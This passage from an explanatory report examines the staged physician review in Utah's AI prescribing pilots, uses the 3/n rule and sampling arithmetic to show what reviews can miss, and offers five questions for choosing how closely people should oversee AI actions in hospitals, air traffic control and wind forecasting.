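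ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company's description of three stages. The last column below uses the 3/*n* rule to show, with 95 per cent confidence, how high the true rate of serious errors could still be if physicians found none.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Error rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two independently approve each prescription before it reaches the patient | About 3% |
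| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | About 0.6% |
| 3 | The rest | One reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or escalation | Depends on the sample |

An error that affects one patient in 100 has a 37 per cent chance of not occurring in the first 100 patients, and an error that affects one in 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance. These figures hold only if physicians notice every error. If the two physicians together missed 18 per cent of errors, as in the face-matching example, the limit for the first stage would rise from 3 to about 3.7 per cent.

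To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. An AI that physicians would agree with on 93 per cent of all such patients would still have a 29 per cent chance of reaching 95 per cent on the first 100. A debatable choice of cream also lowers the agreement rate as much as a dangerous prescription does. The absence of serious adverse events is weak evidence too, because acne creams rarely cause them quickly. For example, doctors advise against some of these creams in pregnancy, but the first two stages could end after 12 weeks, before any harm to a baby became apparent.

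The person's role changes more between the first two stages than the word "review" suggests. In the first stage, physicians are in the loop. In the second, a patient may have used the wrong cream for a week before anyone looks at her case. In the third, most prescriptions get no human check unless something visibly goes wrong. If the AI then issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one is seriously wrong, the monthly sample has a 10 per cent chance of including it. Over nine months with one such error each month, there is a 39 per cent chance that the samples would miss all nine.

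This may be reasonable for acne, where most mistakes are mild and patients can stop the treatment, but not for a drug that could kill someone within a day. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. He said he hoped to treat patients from the age of 13 and saw promise in areas such as urinary tract infections and influenza. Good results in adults with acne would be weak evidence of good results in those patients, so each new use should start again at the first stage.

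The state also tries to stop the company from shifting blame to others. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla fully responsible for monitoring the pilot and bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical harm that the AI's outputs cause. This addresses one of Green's objections but does not make the physicians' checks more accurate.

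An earlier Utah pilot, which allows an AI from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, was more contentious. Physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern, which the Utah Department of Commerce answered in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous".

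Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months, when physicians were still in the loop. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. The sample was small and the physicians worked with Doctronic, so the state has begun an independent review. The first stage is useful because it reveals disagreements, here over 9 per cent of the renewal recommendations, while a physician can still stop the prescription.

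Utah may turn these experiments into law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a November 2026 draft that sorts clinical AI by what happens before a clinician decides. An "assistive" system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides. A "directive" system acts under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action later. An "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. A review is meaningful only if a provider evaluates "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. A physician who approved a batch of prescriptions after reading a summary would not meet that definition.

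### Five questions for choosing a model

An organisation can choose a model by asking five questions about each action that could cause serious harm.

1. **How much time is there?** Compare the time before the action must take effect with the time a person needs to notice, understand and decide. If she cannot finish in time, use an automatic safeguard and limits that people set in advance.
2. **Can people undo the consequences?** If they can, a person on the loop or a later review may be enough. If they can't, any useful human check has to come before the action.
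3. **Who is more accurate on this subtask?** Test the person, the AI and the two together on the same cases, and score severe errors separately. If each is better at different parts, divide the work.
4. **Does the reviewer have independent information?** If she sees only what the AI sees, give her another source or expect her to miss many of its errors.
5. **Can she keep up her skill?** If the job no longer gives her enough practice, provide it through manual work or a simulator. If that is impossible, do not count on her to take over.

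The answers can conflict. For example, an action may be irreversible, which favours requiring human approval, while the only available reviewer is less accurate than the AI and has no information the AI lacks. Her approval would then give false reassurance. The organisation would do better to give her new information, add a safeguard that works differently, or limit what the AI may do. Even with a good reviewer, it should assume no more risk reduction than safety engineers credit to an operator responding to an alarm, unless test results support a higher figure.

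None of the five questions leads directly to symbiotic teaming. It makes sense only as an addition to an arrangement that already works, and only when the same person and AI will work together for months and the organisation can keep retesting them as they adapt.

The table applies the questions to three hypothetical tasks.

| Question | Changing a hospital's dose table | Keeping aircraft apart | Forecasting wind power |
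|---|---|---|---|
| **Time** | Hours | Minutes | 15 minutes until the next forecast |
| **Can people undo it?** | Not after a nurse gives the dose | Often, while the aircraft are far apart | Yes, with the next forecast |
| **Who is more accurate?** | The pharmacist on doses, the AI agent on code | The tool in settled weather, the controller near storms | The AI |
| **Independent information?** | Yes, a published drug reference | Yes, pilots' radio reports | No, the same weather data |
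| **Can skill be kept up?** | Yes, through daily work | Yes, if she rotates tasks | With difficulty |
| **Model** | Human-in-the-loop | Mixed-initiative | No routine human check |

The dose table suits human-in-the-loop work because the pharmacist has time, knowledge and a separate source to check against. The software should block the update until she has approved the list of changed doses.

Keeping aircraft apart suits mixed-initiative work because neither the tool nor the controller is better in all conditions. The tool can handle level flights in settled weather while the controller handles flights near storms. The provider would still have to plan for handover time and rotate the work, as described earlier.

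A human check adds little to the wind forecast, even though there is time for one. Suppose 1 per cent of forecasts are seriously wrong. An engineer who looks at the same weather data might catch a fifth of those and spoil 1 per cent of the good ones. The error rate would then rise from 1 to about 1.8 per cent. The grid operator could instead compare each forecast with the power that actually arrives, keep reserve power ready and alert an engineer when the two diverge. If she learns that a wind farm will close for repairs, she can enter this into the system. Her judgement may be valuable in deciding what to do about a shortage, which is a separate action.

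The law may require a person even where the answers to these questions suggest that they add little. For example, US reactor operators must work the controls themselves, whatever an AI recommends. In such cases, the organisation can still use the last three questions to work out what information and practice the person needs.

It should also ask all five questions again whenever the AI, the staff or the task changes. Utah has set conditions for loosening oversight, and an organisation should also set conditions for tightening it. A hospital could decide in advance that a person must go back to approving every case if it installs a new scanner, if staff miss their target for catching planted errors, or if one serious mistake occurs.
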